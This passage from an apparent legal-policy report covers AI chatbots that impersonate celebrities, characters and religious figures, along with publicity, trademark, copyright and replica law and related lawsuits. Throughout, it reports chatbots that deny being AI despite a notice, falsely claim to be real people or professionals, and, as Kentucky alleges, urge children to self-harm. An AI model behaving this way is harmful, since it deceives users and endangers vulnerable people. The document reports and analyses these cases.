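| --- | --- | --- |
| Misused | 50,000 | 47,500 |
| Harmless | 9,950,000 | 99,500 |
| Total | 10,000,000 | 147,000 |

About a third of the flags are correct (47,500 of 147,000). Harmless chatbots outnumber misused ones by 199 to 1, so even a small error rate among the harmless ones produces more false flags than correct ones, even when nearly every misused chatbot is flagged.

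Reducing false alarms raises the share of correct flags more than catching the last few misused chatbots does. If the detector wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless chatbots instead of 1%, about 83% of its flags would be right. Müller and Choong's speech detector has an average error rate of 5.5%. A detector that misjudged both harmless and misused chatbots at that rate would produce nearly 550,000 false alarms, and only about 8% of its flags would be right.

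How much these false alarms matter depends on what the site does with flagged chatbots. Automatically deleting them all would remove 99,500 harmless chatbots in the first example, many of them fan fiction. If moderators instead spent two minutes on each flag, the work would take 4,900 hours, which a large company can afford. A site could also start with its most used characters. On Character.AI, the top 1.6% accounted for over 80% of all interactions. On a site with 10 million chatbots, that share would be 160,000, not many more than the detector flagged. Checking them all would cover most of what users encounter, though it would miss an obscure chatbot built to defraud a few people.

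### What a match leaves undecided

All these figures assume that someone has defined misuse. Matching software finds resemblance, and the platform rules on impersonation turn mostly on other things.

A good voice matcher would flag the licensed replica of Michael Caine's voice just as readily as a criminal's clone, because a match doesn't show whether he gave permission. A platform could check matches against a register of licences, but the register would need to record each licence's terms as well as the names to deal with disputes like the one over Kristen Bell's voice.

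Software can detect a parody label, but the label does not determine whether a chatbot is a parody, as with Meta's celebrity chatbots. A language model could judge whether a chatbot is mocking a singer or merely posing as her, but people would often disagree with it, and a moderator would still have to decide.

Disclosure is easier to check because a program can confirm that a page carries an AI notice. But a chatbot can contradict its notice in conversation, as the Mahomes chatbot did. A platform could test for such contradictions by having software ask each flagged chatbot whether it is human, several times and in different words. The test would cost little and would not require anyone to read users' private chats.

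Conduct is the hardest thing to establish from a profile. A search for Rey's name would quickly find her page, but the page would not show the advice she gave Emma. A system that looks only for familiar personas would also miss harmful stock characters.

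## What real people can stop: right of publicity and digital replica laws

If Taylor Swift finds an unapproved chatbot of herself, her main legal claim in the United States is under the right of publicity, a person's right to control commercial use of their name, likeness or voice. This right comes from state law, so what she must prove depends on the state.

In New York, a claimant must show that the defendant used her name, picture or voice within the state, for advertising or trade, and without her written consent. *Lehrman v. Lovo, Inc* (Oetken, 2025), a federal court ruling on cloned voices, sets out these elements and the one-year deadline for suing. California offers two kinds of claim. One is a statutory claim against anyone who knowingly uses a person's name, voice, signature, photograph or likeness on products or in advertising. The other, developed by judges, is broader and applies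 to taking advantage of someone's identity without consent.

A case can depend on which state's law applies. Marilyn Monroe died in Los Angeles, and California protects a person's identity for 70 years after death. But her executors had told the tax authorities that her home was in New York, which did not protect identity after death at the time. In 2012, a federal appeals court held her estate's successors to that statement and ruled against them.

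Under these rules, a claimant does not have to show that the imitation fooled anyone or gave bad advice. The right protects a person's control over her identity, not the user's judgement. Swift might be able to shut down an accurate and harmless chatbot that a fan built of her without permission, but fans would have no publicity claim over bad advice from a chatbot she had licensed.

### A singer, a game-show host and two barflies

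In 1985, the advertising agency Young & Rubicam wanted Bette Midler to sing "Do You Want To Dance" in a car commercial for Ford. Her manager refused. The agency then hired Ula Hedwig, who had been one of Midler's backing singers for ten years, played her Midler's record and told her to sound as much like it as possible. Friends of Hedwig thought they were hearing Midler. The agency had a licence for the song and used neither Midler's name nor her picture.

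In *Midler v. Ford Motor Co*, Noonan (1988) wrote that California's statute didn't help Midler because the voice in the commercial was Hedwig's and "likeness" meant a visual image. But the appeals court let her sue under the broader, judge-made right. It held narrowly that sellers commit a wrong when they deliberately imitate the distinctive, widely known voice of a professional singer to sell a product. The agency's call to her manager counted against it because the request suggested that her voice had value. Midler eventually won $400,000, according to *J385*, a University of Oregon course page on communication law.

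Like Hedwig's imitation of Bette Midler, a voice clone produces new sounds that resemble someone else's recordings. In 2024, Scarlett Johansson said that she had refused to lend her voice to ChatGPT and that OpenAI had then released a voice "eerily similar" to hers. OpenAI said the voice belonged to another actress but withdrew it, so no court had to decide how far *Midler* applied.

Vanna White's case went further, because the imitation had neither her face nor her voice. White turns the letters on the game show *Wheel of Fortune*, and a Samsung advertisement for video recorders showed a robot in a wig, gown and jewellery beside a similar letter board, with a caption about the longest-running game show in 2012. In 1992, the court that had decided *Midler* ruled that the robot was not White's "likeness" under the statute, but that a jury could find Samsung had used her identity. The University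 of Oregon records an award of $403,000.

No single feature identified White, but together the features left little doubt about who was meant. The same reasoning could apply to a chatbot that never uses Swift's name but has her hair, her cats and a tour bus in Nashville. A maker who changes the name to get past a platform's blocklist might still face a publicity claim.

The third case set actors against the owner of their characters. Host International opened airport bars modelled on the one in the comedy *Cheers*, under licence from Paramount, the show's owner. Each bar had two robots that resembled George Wendt and John Ratzenberger, who had played the regular customers Norm and Cliff. Host argued that the robots portrayed only Paramount's characters. In *Wendt v. Host* (1997), the appeals court ruled that an actor doesn't give up control of his likeness by playing a part, and that a jury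 should compare the robots with the men. The parties settled before a jury heard the case.

A company that builds a film character into a chatbot may therefore need permission from both the studio and the actor. When Meta's assistant spoke as Anna from *Frozen*, Meta had Kristen Bell's permission but not Disney's, the reverse of Host's position. If the Daenerys chatbot in Garcia's case used only text, the actress Emilia Clarke would probably have no claim, but she probably would if it also used her face.

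All three decisions came from one federal appeals court interpreting California law, and courts elsewhere need not follow them. The imitations also helped sell other products, namely cars, video recorders and beer. With a chatbot, the imitation is usually the product itself. This makes the commercial use more obvious, but it also gives the developer a better argument that it has created a work of expression.

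### Defences for a chatbot that says it is the star

The First Amendment's protection of free speech limits publicity rights in the US. Most clearly, a newspaper may print Swift's photograph beside a report on chatbots without paying her. A chatbot that quotes a senator's speeches and cites the source of each quotation could reasonably claim similar protection. One that speaks as the senator and invents new statements would have a weaker claim, particularly since imitations of public figures sometimes misstate their views.

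The law also protects parody. Samsung said its robot was a joke about White, but the court replied that any joke was secondary to selling video recorders. If Meta defended its flirtatious Swift chatbots as parodies, a court could respond similarly.

California has a further test, which its Supreme Court adopted in 2001 in a case about T-shirts with charcoal drawings of the Three Stooges, a comedy trio. The test is whether the celebrity's likeness is raw material for something new or the "sum and substance" of the work. The artist lost because the drawings, though skilful, added too little. Two years later, a publisher won a case over a comic book that had turned the musicians Johnny and Edgar Winter into villains who were half human and half worm.

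Video games are the closest comparison to chatbots. In 2011, the band No Doubt defeated this defence in a case about a game with realistic avatars of its members, which could perform songs the band had never agreed to sing. The defence failed because the avatars were still doing what had made the band famous. In a 2013 case about college football players, users' ability to alter the avatars did not help the game's maker.

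The developer of a Swift chatbot would point out that every sentence is new and that the user helps write the story. This argument is fair for a chatbot in which Swift runs a bakery on Mars, but much weaker for one that claims to be the real singer and invites the user to her house, because it offers the star herself and adds only her availability. Horwitz, in *Taken*, quotes Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor, who doubted that Meta's celebrity chatbots were new enough to qualify, since they simply used the stars' images.

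The company may have a separate defence if a user made the chatbot. Section 230, a federal law, generally protects websites from liability for what users post, with an exception for intellectual property. Appeals courts disagree about whether the exception includes state publicity rights. The court covering California has limited it to federal rights, which favours the platforms, while the one covering Pennsylvania has not. Courts have also not settled whether Section 230 covers replies that the company's own model generates, such as the chatbot's invitation to Nashville.

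### False endorsement under federal law

Celebrities can also sue for false endorsement under the Lanham Act, the main federal trademark statute. It covers conduct likely to deceive people about someone's "affiliation, connection, or association" with a business, or approval of its goods (quoted in WIPO's *Can Distinctiveness of Musical Indentity be Protected under U.S. Law?*, 2007). Courts treat the celebrity's identity somewhat like a trademark and assess the likelihood of confusion, meaning whether buyers would probably mistake who made or approved the product.

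The singer Tom Waits, who refuses on principle to do commercials, won claims against the snack company Frito-Lay for taking his voice and for false endorsement after it hired someone to imitate his gravelly voice. Lexplug's *Waits v. Frito-Lay, Inc* summarises the appeals court's decision that deliberate imitation of this kind could support both claims.

This test comes closer to addressing unearned trust, because it concerns what the public believes. But a misled fan cannot use it, since only people with a commercial interest at stake may sue under the Act. A prominent notice that Swift has no connection with a chatbot would weaken her false-endorsement claim more than her publicity claim, which doesn't depend on confusion. If the chatbot then told users that it was Swift and that the notice was wrong, she could use those statements as evidence.

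### Recent rulings on cloned voices

Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage are voice actors. Anonymous buyers on Fiverr, a site for hiring freelancers, paid him $1,200 and her $400 for recordings, and assured them that the recordings were for research or internal tests. Lehrman later heard a voice that sounded like his narrating a podcast he had never recorded. The voice was "Kyle Snow", a product of the AI company Lovo, which also sold a voice called "Sally Coleman" that sounded like Sage's. As in Garcia's case, the court took these allegations as true at this stage.

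In July 2025, Oetken allowed their publicity claims to continue. Lovo had argued that New York must have meant to exclude living people from its rules on replicas, because in 2021 it passed a law specifically about replicas of the dead. Oetken reasoned that legislators had no need to mention the living, because the state's highest court had already held in 2018 that a computer-generated image of a living person could count as a portrait. He applied the same reasoning to voices. He also found that inventing the names Kyle Snow and Sally Coleman didn't protect Lovo, since anyone could then escape the law by renaming a clone.

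The ruling also eased the one-year time limit. The year normally starts when an offending picture or recording first appears, but a clone keeps producing new recordings, and each might count as a new publication.

The false-endorsement claim failed because the actors' voices were what they sold, whereas a trademark identifies the seller. The actors' obscurity was not the reason. Oetken compared the claim to an earlier case in which Babe Ruth's daughters could not use trademark law to stop a baseball calendar containing his photographs. If the actors' voices were trademarks, Lehrman might be able to sue a newcomer who happened to sound like him. Copyright didn't cover the clones either, because it protects a particular recording and not the voice in it.

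The case has not reached trial. Bloomberg Law's *Voice Actors' Suit Against Lovo Paused Amid AI Firm's Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that Lovo filed for bankruptcy and listed assets of $245,224, and that Oetken paused the proceedings in May. Even people with a clear legal right may recover little from a start-up with so few assets.

David Greene, a former National Public Radio host, alleges that the default male voice in NotebookLM, a Google product that turns documents into podcasts, copies his tone, cadence and mannerisms. Google moved the case to federal court, arguing that it was about copying his recordings and so fell under copyright law. In July 2026, the judge in *Greene v. Google LLC*, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sent the case back to state court. He found that Greene was complaining about what the product sounds like, not what Google fed into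 it, and that the claims matched Midler's "but with AI rather than a voice actor".

In October, a state judge rejected Google's request to dismiss the case (Coats, 2026, *Google Must Answer Former NPR Host's AI Voice Claims In Court*). Greene still has to prove that the voice imitates his. If Google had hired an actor who naturally sounded like him, *Midler* would help Greene only if he could show that Google had set out to imitate him.

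Similarly, in September 2026 the Tokyo District Court recognised publicity rights in a voice for the first time in Japan, in a case brought by the anime actor Kenjiro Tsuda. A TikTok account with over 200,000 subscribers, named "Nanami" after one of his best-known characters, had used a clone of his baritone to narrate more than 180 videos about urban legends. *Tokyo court grants legal protection to human voices in AI clone case* (Yamaguchi, 2026) reports that the court nevertheless refused to order the videos' deletion because the account had already closed.

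In another case, musicians have sued the AI music company Suno, saying that people can enter an artist's name and receive songs, descriptions and cover art that evoke that artist. A federal judge in Massachusetts let the publicity claims go forward, according to *Your voice is not a genre* (The Tokyo Ticker, 2026). If the musicians win, a chatbot company might be liable for answering the request "talk to me as Taylor Swift", even if nobody had published a Swift chatbot.

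### Digital replica statutes and bills

Legislators have begun to act while these cases are still pending. HHR Art Law's *Lehrman v. Lovo, Inc* (2025) reports that the US Copyright Office concluded that "new federal legislation is urgently needed". Several states had already begun to pass their own laws, most of which cover digital replicas, realistic computer-generated versions of a person's voice or appearance.

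| Law | Status in late 2026 | Interactive chatbot | Company hosting it | The dead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tennessee's ELVIS Act | In force since July 2024 | Yes, if it uses a voice or likeness | Liable if it knows the use is unauthorised, or if imitation is its tool's main purpose | 10 years, and longer while commercial use continues |
| California's publicity and replica laws | In force; rules on replicas of the dead since January 2025 | Yes for a living person's name, face or voice in a product; unclear for replicas of the dead | Possibly, subject to Section 230 | 70 years |
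| New York's publicity and replica laws | In force; rules on the dead since 2021 | Yes for a living person's name, picture or voice in trade; unclear for dead performers | Possibly, subject to Section 230 | 40 years |
| Federal NO FAKES bill | Passed by a Senate committee in June; not law | Yes, if it has a realistic voice or face | Liable if it knows the replica is unauthorised | Up to 70 years in earlier versions |
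| Danish draft law | Draft on 1 June, with a planned start on 1 July | Yes, if it realistically imitates a face or voice | Must deal with reports under EU rules | 50 years |

Tennessee's law covers simulated voices as well as real ones, which closes the gap that defeated Midler's claim under California's statute. It defines a voice as a sound that people can readily attribute to a particular person. It also covers toolmakers, but only those whose software mainly produces unauthorised imitations. A site for cloning country singers' voices might be covered, while a general chatbot that can imitate Dolly Parton among many other things probably wouldn't be.

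California's rules on replicas of the dead cover recordings and "expressive audiovisual works", terms that fit a film better than a live conversation. Another California law, in force since 2025, voids a contract clause that lets a company replace a performer's work with a digital replica if the clause isn't reasonably specific about the intended uses and the performer had no lawyer or union to negotiate it. That could help an actor resist a vague licence for an AI persona, but it wouldn't regulate the advice the persona gives.

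New York's right of publicity law for dead people covers only those who lived in the state and died after it took effect in May 2021, so Marilyn Monroe's estate cannot use it.

The NO FAKES bill would create the first federal right of this kind and give it to everyone, famous or not. Companies could be liable for distributing a replica as well as for making one, according to *Senate Committee Advances Bill to Protect Name, Image, Likeness and Voice* (Donaldson, 2026). Because the new right would be federal intellectual property, platforms could not easily use Section 230 as a defense. A host would still have to know that the person portrayed had not agreed before it could be liable, as Piracy Monitor's *US bi-partisan support for AI deepfakes bill to protect intellectual property rights* explains, so liability would depend largely on someone notifying the host.

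The Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved the deepfake bill on 18 June. Senator Marsha Blackburn, one of its lead sponsors, tried to pass it in the full Senate on 30 September, but her fellow Republican Ted Cruz alone blocked it, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026).

Denmark's draft law would protect a person's likeness under copyright law. It has one rule for artists' performances and another for everyone's personal characteristics, according to Mondaq's *The Danish Copyright Act*. Making a realistic imitation of someone available would require that person's consent. EPRS (2026), the European Parliament's research service, explains that the draft is meant to trigger the EU's existing procedures for reporting and removing illegal content. A Danish singer could then ask a platform to remove an imitation of her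 without first winning a lawsuit, which would help people who can't afford one.

Laws aimed at realistic faces and voices don't cover many familiar personas. Many chatbots on Character.AI consist of a name, a small picture and text. If the picture is an ordinary photograph and there is no voice, the chatbot may contain no digital replica, and a singer it imitates has to rely on the older right of publicity. The chatbot can still claim to be her, and the experiments with private messages suggest that text alone can fool people who know the person well.

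### Free-expression objections

Alex Kozinski, a judge on the same court who wanted it to rehear *White*, wrote a famous dissent. He argued that the ruling made it unlawful for advertisers merely to remind people of a celebrity. Culture depends on borrowing, he reasoned, and a right that covers anything evoking White takes material away from everyone else. Viewers identified her largely by the letter board, and she didn't own *Wheel of Fortune*. The same objection applies to legal claims over an AI persona that borrows a type, such as the heartbroken country singer, that several real people fit.

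Opponents of NO FAKES worry more about how platforms would react than about how courts would rule. Ground News' *AI Deepfakes Bill Advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* reports opposition from the American Civil Liberties Union and from NetChoice, a trade group for internet companies, and gives $750,000 as the maximum penalty. NetChoice argues that platforms would remove lawful material to be safe, and a simple calculation supports this. If a satirical chatbot of a politician earns its host $50 a year and the host risks the full penalty, the host does better to delete it whenever it thinks the chance of losing is greater than 1 in 15,000. A complaint from the politician could therefore be enough to get the chatbot removed, even if the politician were wrong about the law.

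Several senators who voted for the bill in committee shared some of these concerns. According to Cogent Strategies' *Your Face, Your Voice, Your Right*, Cruz, Mike Lee and Eric Schmitt raised First Amendment concerns, and Alex Padilla raised concerns about the duties on platforms. The sponsors had already added free speech protections and exemptions for libraries, archives and researchers to the 2026 version. Denmark's draft also exempts satire, parody and social criticism, unless the imitation is misinformation that could seriously endanger other people's rights or interests, according to the European Commission's IP Helpdesk's *Denmark's proposed copyright rules* (2026).

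These exceptions help a defendant who can afford to argue them more than a teenager whose joke chatbot has been deleted, because the platform has little reason to defend it. Penalties for false complaints and a quick way to restore deleted chatbots would reduce the problem without weakening a singer's claim against a chatbot that impersonates her to fans.

A right that people can sell may work against them. Oetken describes how the ocean explorer Jacques Cousteau assigned his rights to a society, which then stopped his granddaughter from using his name and likeness in her business. A young actor who signs away the rights to her digital double could end up competing with it. NO FAKES would limit licences for replicas to ten years, according to Ground News.

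### Figures for whom nobody can sue

Living clergy have the same rights as anyone else. Mike Schmitz, the American priest, could bring a publicity claim over fake videos of himself if the makers used them commercially. A recent saint may still be within the term of protection after death. Carlo Acutis, whom the Catholic Church canonised in 2025, died in 2006, so a 50-year term like Denmark's would run until 2056. Jesus, Muhammad and the Buddha are far outside any of these terms, as are Napoleon and Cleopatra.

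A longer term wouldn't solve the problem, because someone would still have to hold the right. A judge who gave the right to Jesus's likeness to the Catholic Church would be ruling against Baptists and the Orthodox, and American courts are not allowed to settle questions of religious doctrine. If every Christian could sue, any developer of a Bible app would need the consent of people who disagree about what Jesus taught. There are good reasons to let anyone portray him, as painters, novelists and film-makers have long done.

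As a result, nobody can withdraw the persona with perhaps the greatest authority over its users. Swift can object to a chatbot that claims to be her, and if she wins, the false claim is removed along with the chatbot, but nobody can do this for the four chatbots that told Verhoef they were Jesus.

If an app copied the face of an actor who had played Jesus on television, he might have a claim like Wendt and Ratzenberger's. But winning would give him control only of his own face, and the developer could give the app a different one and still have it answer as Jesus.

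## What owners of characters and brands can stop, and what protects users

Disney, which has a large legal department, owns Rey, Moana and the X-Men, while no one owns Jesus. In September 2025, the company sent Character.AI a letter demanding that it immediately stop using Disney's characters without permission.

### Disney's letter and what followed

Disney sent a company a letter complaining about chatbots that imitated characters from its classic films, Pixar, Star Wars and Marvel. According to Axios' *Scoop*, Disney accused the company of infringing copyrights and trademarks and asked for written confirmation that it would stop. Otherwise, Disney said it would take "all necessary means" to protect its brands.

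The letter relied partly on harm to children. It cited the ParentsTogether tests, published a few weeks earlier, and called some of the chatbots "sexually exploitive and otherwise harmful and dangerous to children". But the injury Disney claimed was to its own reputation. Another passage, quoted by the Disney fan news site WDWNT (2025), is close to a complaint about unearned trust. It says the chatbots led people, including "vulnerable young people", to believe they were interacting with Disney's characters.

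Character.AI replied that users make all the characters on its site, but that owners may decide how people interact with their property. It said it had removed the characters Disney reported. It also invited owners to work with it on "controlled, engaging and revenue-generating experiences" for fans.

Other companies' characters remained available on Character.AI. No Film School's *Disney Sends Character.AI a Cease and Desist* mentions chatbots of characters from the film *KPop Demon Hunters* and the game series *Resident Evil*.

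Disney never had to test its claims against Character.AI in court. Character.AI's chief executive, Karandeep Anand, later left to run technology at Disney (Lang, 2026, *Character.AI Bankruptcy*), and Disney took on 66 of the company's 86 employees (Stenlund, 2026, *Disney tog 66 av 86 anställda*). The licence Disney won at the bankruptcy auction is perpetual but not exclusive, so Disney could use the technology for official chatbots of its own characters while the site's new owner continues to use it.

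### Trademark and the question of who is behind a chatbot

A trademark shows buyers which company a product comes from. A character's name or picture can be a trademark if a company uses it to sell things such as toys and apps. To win an infringement case, the owner usually has to show a likelihood of confusion.

American courts weigh several factors to decide whether a newcomer's product is likely to confuse buyers, and the list varies slightly by region. They consider how well known the older mark is, how closely the newcomer's version resembles it, and how related the two products are. They also ask whether anyone has actually been confused, whether the newcomer meant to profit from the older mark, and how carefully people buy such products. A parent who knows that a small start-up built a chatbot still counts as confused if she assumes that Disney licensed it.

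The owner of a nationally famous mark can also sue for dilution, which doesn't require confusion. Other uses can dilute a mark by blurring, which makes it less distinctive, or by tarnishment, which associates it with something unsavoury. Disney's objection to sexually exploitative chatbots resembles a tarnishment claim.

Courts have left some room for artists to use trademarks. Under a 1989 ruling about the film *Ginger and Fred*, many courts allowed a name in an expressive work if it was relevant to the work and not explicitly misleading. The Supreme Court narrowed this protection in *Jack Daniel's v. VIP Products* (2023), holding that it does not apply when someone uses another company's mark to brand their own goods, even as a joke. VIP sold a squeaky dog toy called Bad Spaniels, shaped like a Jack Daniel's whiskey bottle, with jokes about dog excrement on the label. In 2025, the trial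 judge found that buyers were unlikely to be confused but that the toy tarnished the whiskey's reputation.

A fan who publishes a chatbot called Rey on Character.AI could argue that the name only tells users which character they will be talking to, much as a title describes a story, since the brand on the page is Character.AI's. That argument is still available after *Jack Daniel's*, but it would be much weaker for a company selling an app called Rey, because the name would then be the product's brand.

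### One chatbot with and without a notice

Suppose a developer charges $5 a month for "Elsa's Story Time", a chatbot that looks and talks like Elsa from *Frozen* and tells bedtime stories to young children. One version has no notice, and the other has a notice on every screen that it is unofficial and that Disney has not approved it.

In a hypothetical survey, 30% of parents shown a children's app without a notice say that Disney made or approved it, compared with 17% of those shown the app with a notice. Some people guess "Disney" about any children's app, so the researchers also show a similar app with an invented ice queen, and 12% say the same about that one. Subtracting this 12% leaves 18% confused without the notice and 5% with it. Courts often treat a figure above 15% as support for the trademark owner and one below 10% as evidence against confusion.

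| Factor | Without notice | With notice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fame of the mark | Favours Disney | Favours Disney |
| Similarity | Favours Disney | Favours Disney |
| Related products | Favours Disney, which sells children's stories and apps | Favours Disney |
| Actual confusion | 18% in the survey | 5% in the survey |
| Developer's intent | Name and face suggest a wish to attract Disney's fans | Notice is some evidence of good faith |
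| Care taken by buyers | Low, since the app is cheap | Helps parents who read the notice |

Disney would probably win against the developer whose version has no notice. The developer who included a notice has a reasonable defence, though Disney could argue that Elsa's name and face attracted parents before they read the notice.

The notice would be little defense against a claim of tarnishment and none against a claim of copyright infringement. It also wouldn't protect a six-year-old who can't read it. If the chatbot told her to keep a secret from her parents, the danger would be the same in both versions.

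### Copyright in a character

Copyright can protect a character as well as the story it comes from. A federal appeals court set out a widely used test in 2015, in a case about replicas of the Batmobile. A character must have physical as well as conceptual qualities, be recognisable as the same character wherever it appears, and be especially distinctive. The Batmobile met this test, and Rey presumably would too, but the "Psychologist" on Character.AI would not, because copyright does not protect stock figures.

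Copying is easiest to prove when it involves a picture, such as a still from a Star Wars film on the chatbot's page. It is harder to prove in text, because copyright doesn't cover the name Rey by itself, or the idea of a brave young woman who grew up on a desert planet. But a chatbot that speaks as her, recalls her past and continues her adventures resembles an unauthorised sequel. In 2009, J.D. Salinger won an injunction against a novel about an elderly version of Holden Caulfield, the narrator of *The Catcher in the Rye*. An appeals court later sent the injunction back because the judge had used the wrong standard, but agreed that Salinger would probably win on copyright.

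Herrera (2026), in *Infringement Through Imitation*, concludes that chatbots of copyrighted characters most likely infringe. The conclusion is strongest for chatbots that reproduce a good deal of the original. A chatbot with Rey's name and a one-line description might help with algebra in an ordinary cheerful voice, which copies very little. If the user then asks about her childhood, the model may produce detailed material from the films, even though the chatbot's maker never supplied it. One conversation can therefore contain both infringing and harmless replies.

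Makers of fan chatbots could claim fair use, an American defence that depends mainly on the purpose of the new work, how creative the original is, how much of it the new work uses and how the new work affects the owner's market. *New currents* places such chatbots in the tradition of fan fiction in which readers write themselves into a story. It describes them as transformative works, because fans add to the original and often change its plot or relationships.

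The legal meaning of "transformative" is narrower. In a 2023 case about Andy Warhol's portrait of the musician Prince, the Supreme Court held that new meaning was not enough when the portrait served much the same commercial purpose as the photograph it was based on. A fan who earns nothing from a chatbot has a better defence than a company that sells subscriptions to a site that hosts them. As studios start to license characters for AI products, they can argue more easily that unlicensed chatbots deprive them of income.

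Copyright eventually expires. Eeyore first appeared in a 1926 book by A.A. Milne, and that version of him has been free for anyone to use in the United States since 2022. Disney could object to a chatbot that copied features of its own drawings, but it could not use copyright to stop a chatbot based on Milne's Eeyore from telling a 13-year-old that her party guests had come to mock her.

### Whether the host is liable

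Character.AI told Disney that users make the characters. This matters legally because copyright law is more lenient toward hosts than toward those who copy. Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, a host can avoid damages over material that users store on its site if it removes the material promptly after a complaint and meets some other conditions. It doesn't have to search for infringing material in advance.

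In March 2026, the Supreme Court's ruling in *Cox v. Sony* also made it harder for owners to hold companies responsible for their customers' copying. The Court ruled that an internet provider was not liable merely because it knew that customers were infringing. The provider must have encouraged the infringement or offered a service tailored to it. Disney could more plausibly make that claim against Character.AI, where many of the characters come from well-known films, than against an ordinary internet provider. But Character.AI could point to its many original characters and its ban on infringement.

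Both protections assume that the user does the copying. On a chatbot site, a fan may contribute only a name, picture and greeting, and the company's model writes every reply. Herrera argues that the company should be liable instead of the user, because it generates, distributes and controls the characters. If a court accepts this, *Cox* would do little to protect the company, and the 1998 law might shield it from liability for the fan's profile page but not for the conversation.

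The company's best reply is that its software only does what users request. Courts have sometimes required a deliberate act of copying before holding the owner of an automated system directly liable. But the software is not quite like a photocopier, because it adds details of Rey's childhood that were not in the material it was given.

Trademark law also leaves much of the searching to owners. In 2010, an appeals court ruled that knowing in general that some sellers offered fakes did not make eBay liable for counterfeit Tiffany jewellery. To be liable, eBay would have had to know about particular listings and continue to serve the sellers. Disney can afford to search for chatbots of its characters, but the author of a moderately successful children's book may never learn that a chatbot of her hero exists.

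### People who register themselves, and apps that pose as brands

Some celebrities have tried to obtain the same kind of right as Disney. In January 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that the actor Matthew McConaughey had secured eight trademark registrations, including one for a recording of his catchphrase "Alright, alright, alright" and others for short video clips of him. Unlike the right of publicity, registration gives him a claim that works nationwide. He can also attach the registration to a complaint, and it may make an AI company's lawyers more cautious.

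The reach of McConaughey's trademark registrations in court is uncertain. Each covers a particular recording or clip used to sell particular goods or services, not every sentence someone could generate in his voice. He would still have to show that a chatbot was likely to confuse people about his involvement, or that the mark was famous enough for a dilution claim. The voice actors who sued Lovo found that a voice may not work as a trademark when it is itself the product.

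The right of publicity may do more for a celebrity than a new trademark registration. Johnny Carson, the American talk-show host, sued a company that sold "Here's Johnny" portable toilets, named after the words that introduced him each night. In 1983 an appeals court rejected his trademark claim because buyers were unlikely to think he was behind the toilets, but it upheld his claim under the right of publicity. Trademark law does stop strangers from registering a living person's name without consent, so a chatbot company can't register Taylor Swift's name as its own.

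Trademark is more useful against AI apps that pose as companies. Suppose a fraudster publishes a support chatbot with a bank's name and logo and asks customers for their passwords. Customers trust it because they think the bank is responsible for it, and trademark law exists to prevent that mistake. The bank and its customers both want the app gone, and the bank doesn't need to prove that any customer lost money. Yinglin Xie and colleagues searched chatbot stores and found that look-alike AI apps are common.

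### Licences and what they control

Owners can also use their rights to charge for access. In December 2025, Disney and OpenAI announced a three-year deal for Sora, OpenAI's video generator. It would have let users make short videos with more than 200 characters from Disney, Pixar, Marvel and Star Wars, and Disney planned to invest $1 billion in OpenAI.

The Walt Disney Company said that the agreement covered no actors' voices or likenesses. It included only animated, masked and creature characters, with Han Solo and Luke Skywalker available in drawn or animated form. These limits would have avoided a dispute like the one over the *Cheers* robots.

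OpenAI also promised age-appropriate policies and controls against illegal or harmful material. According to Axios' *Disney comes to Sora* (2025), OpenAI and Disney set up a joint committee to watch for videos that broke a long "brand appendix", a list of uses Disney did not want associated with its characters. Such a list could help users where their interests match Disney's, for example by excluding sexual or violent material. It might not cover a confident error about medicine unless Disney included medical advice.

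The safeguards never got a proper test, because OpenAI decided in March 2026 to close Sora. Bloomberg's *OpenAI discontinues support for Sora, winds down Disney deal* (2026) reported that Disney and OpenAI were ending their partnership. *Disney And TikTok Partner On Fan-Made Shorts For Disney+* (Lang, 2026) reported that they had not finalised it and that no money had changed hands. Disney's later deal with TikTok gives human creators existing clips and other material to work with, rather than letting users generate new scenes from written requests.

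Videos are also easier to supervise than conversations, because a committee can watch a finished video before it appears on Disney's streaming service. In May 2025, Epic Games released a conversational Darth Vader in the video game *Fortnite*, under licence from Disney. An AI model wrote his lines, and software spoke them in a copy of the late actor James Earl Jones's voice, with his family's permission. The licence and the family's permission did not prevent players from getting Vader to swear on the first day, though the harm was slight and Epic quickly issued a fix.

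An owner may have less control over an official chatbot's words than over a film script. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) warns that the legal status of characters in AI-generated works may be uncertain, and advises owners to have people substantially shape the final result. That advice is easier to follow for a storyboard than for a live chat, where nobody can edit a reply before a child reads it.

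### Kentucky's case against Character.AI

A state attorney general can sue over what a chatbot character says or does without owning the character. In January 2026, Kentucky Attorney General Russell Coleman sued Character.AI's owner and its two founders in a state court. His *Complaint* (2026) alleges that the defendants marketed a dangerous product as harmless entertainment, that chatbots exposed children to sexual and violent material, and that some chatbots called themselves doctors or therapists.

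Coleman quotes Disney's letter as evidence, so a complaint about the company's reputation became part of the state's child safety case. He also argues that the October 2025 limits on minors did not solve the problem, because children could reach open-ended chat by entering a false birth date, and those who stayed within the limits could still use a feature that told romantic and violent stories. Horwitz (2026), in *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges*, reports that in October Coleman added allegations that chatbots had sometimes advised users to cut, starve or kill themselves.

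*Kentucky Sues Character.AI and Its Founders Over Child Safety, Complaint Shows* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the complaint has five counts and asks for $2,000 for each wilful violation. On 7 December, it reported no ruling on the allegations. The total penalty would depend on how the court counts violations. It would be $10 million if the court found one violation for each of 5,000 young users, and could be far higher if the court counted every harmful reply.

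Collecting the money would be harder. The company listed both its assets and its liabilities at between $50 million and $100 million, according to KSL's *Character.AI files for bankruptcy, agrees to sell some assets for $20 million*. Bankruptcy stops most lawsuits against a company, but a state can usually continue one that enforces consumer law. The state can't collect damages or penalties outside the bankruptcy, so Kentucky would have to join the other creditors. The case against the founders could continue separately.

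According to the *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice*, Character.AI wants to sell its assets in bankruptcy "free and clear" of existing claims, so the buyer would generally not have to pay for past harm. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) points out that the company's limits on minors are voluntary, so a buyer could reverse them.

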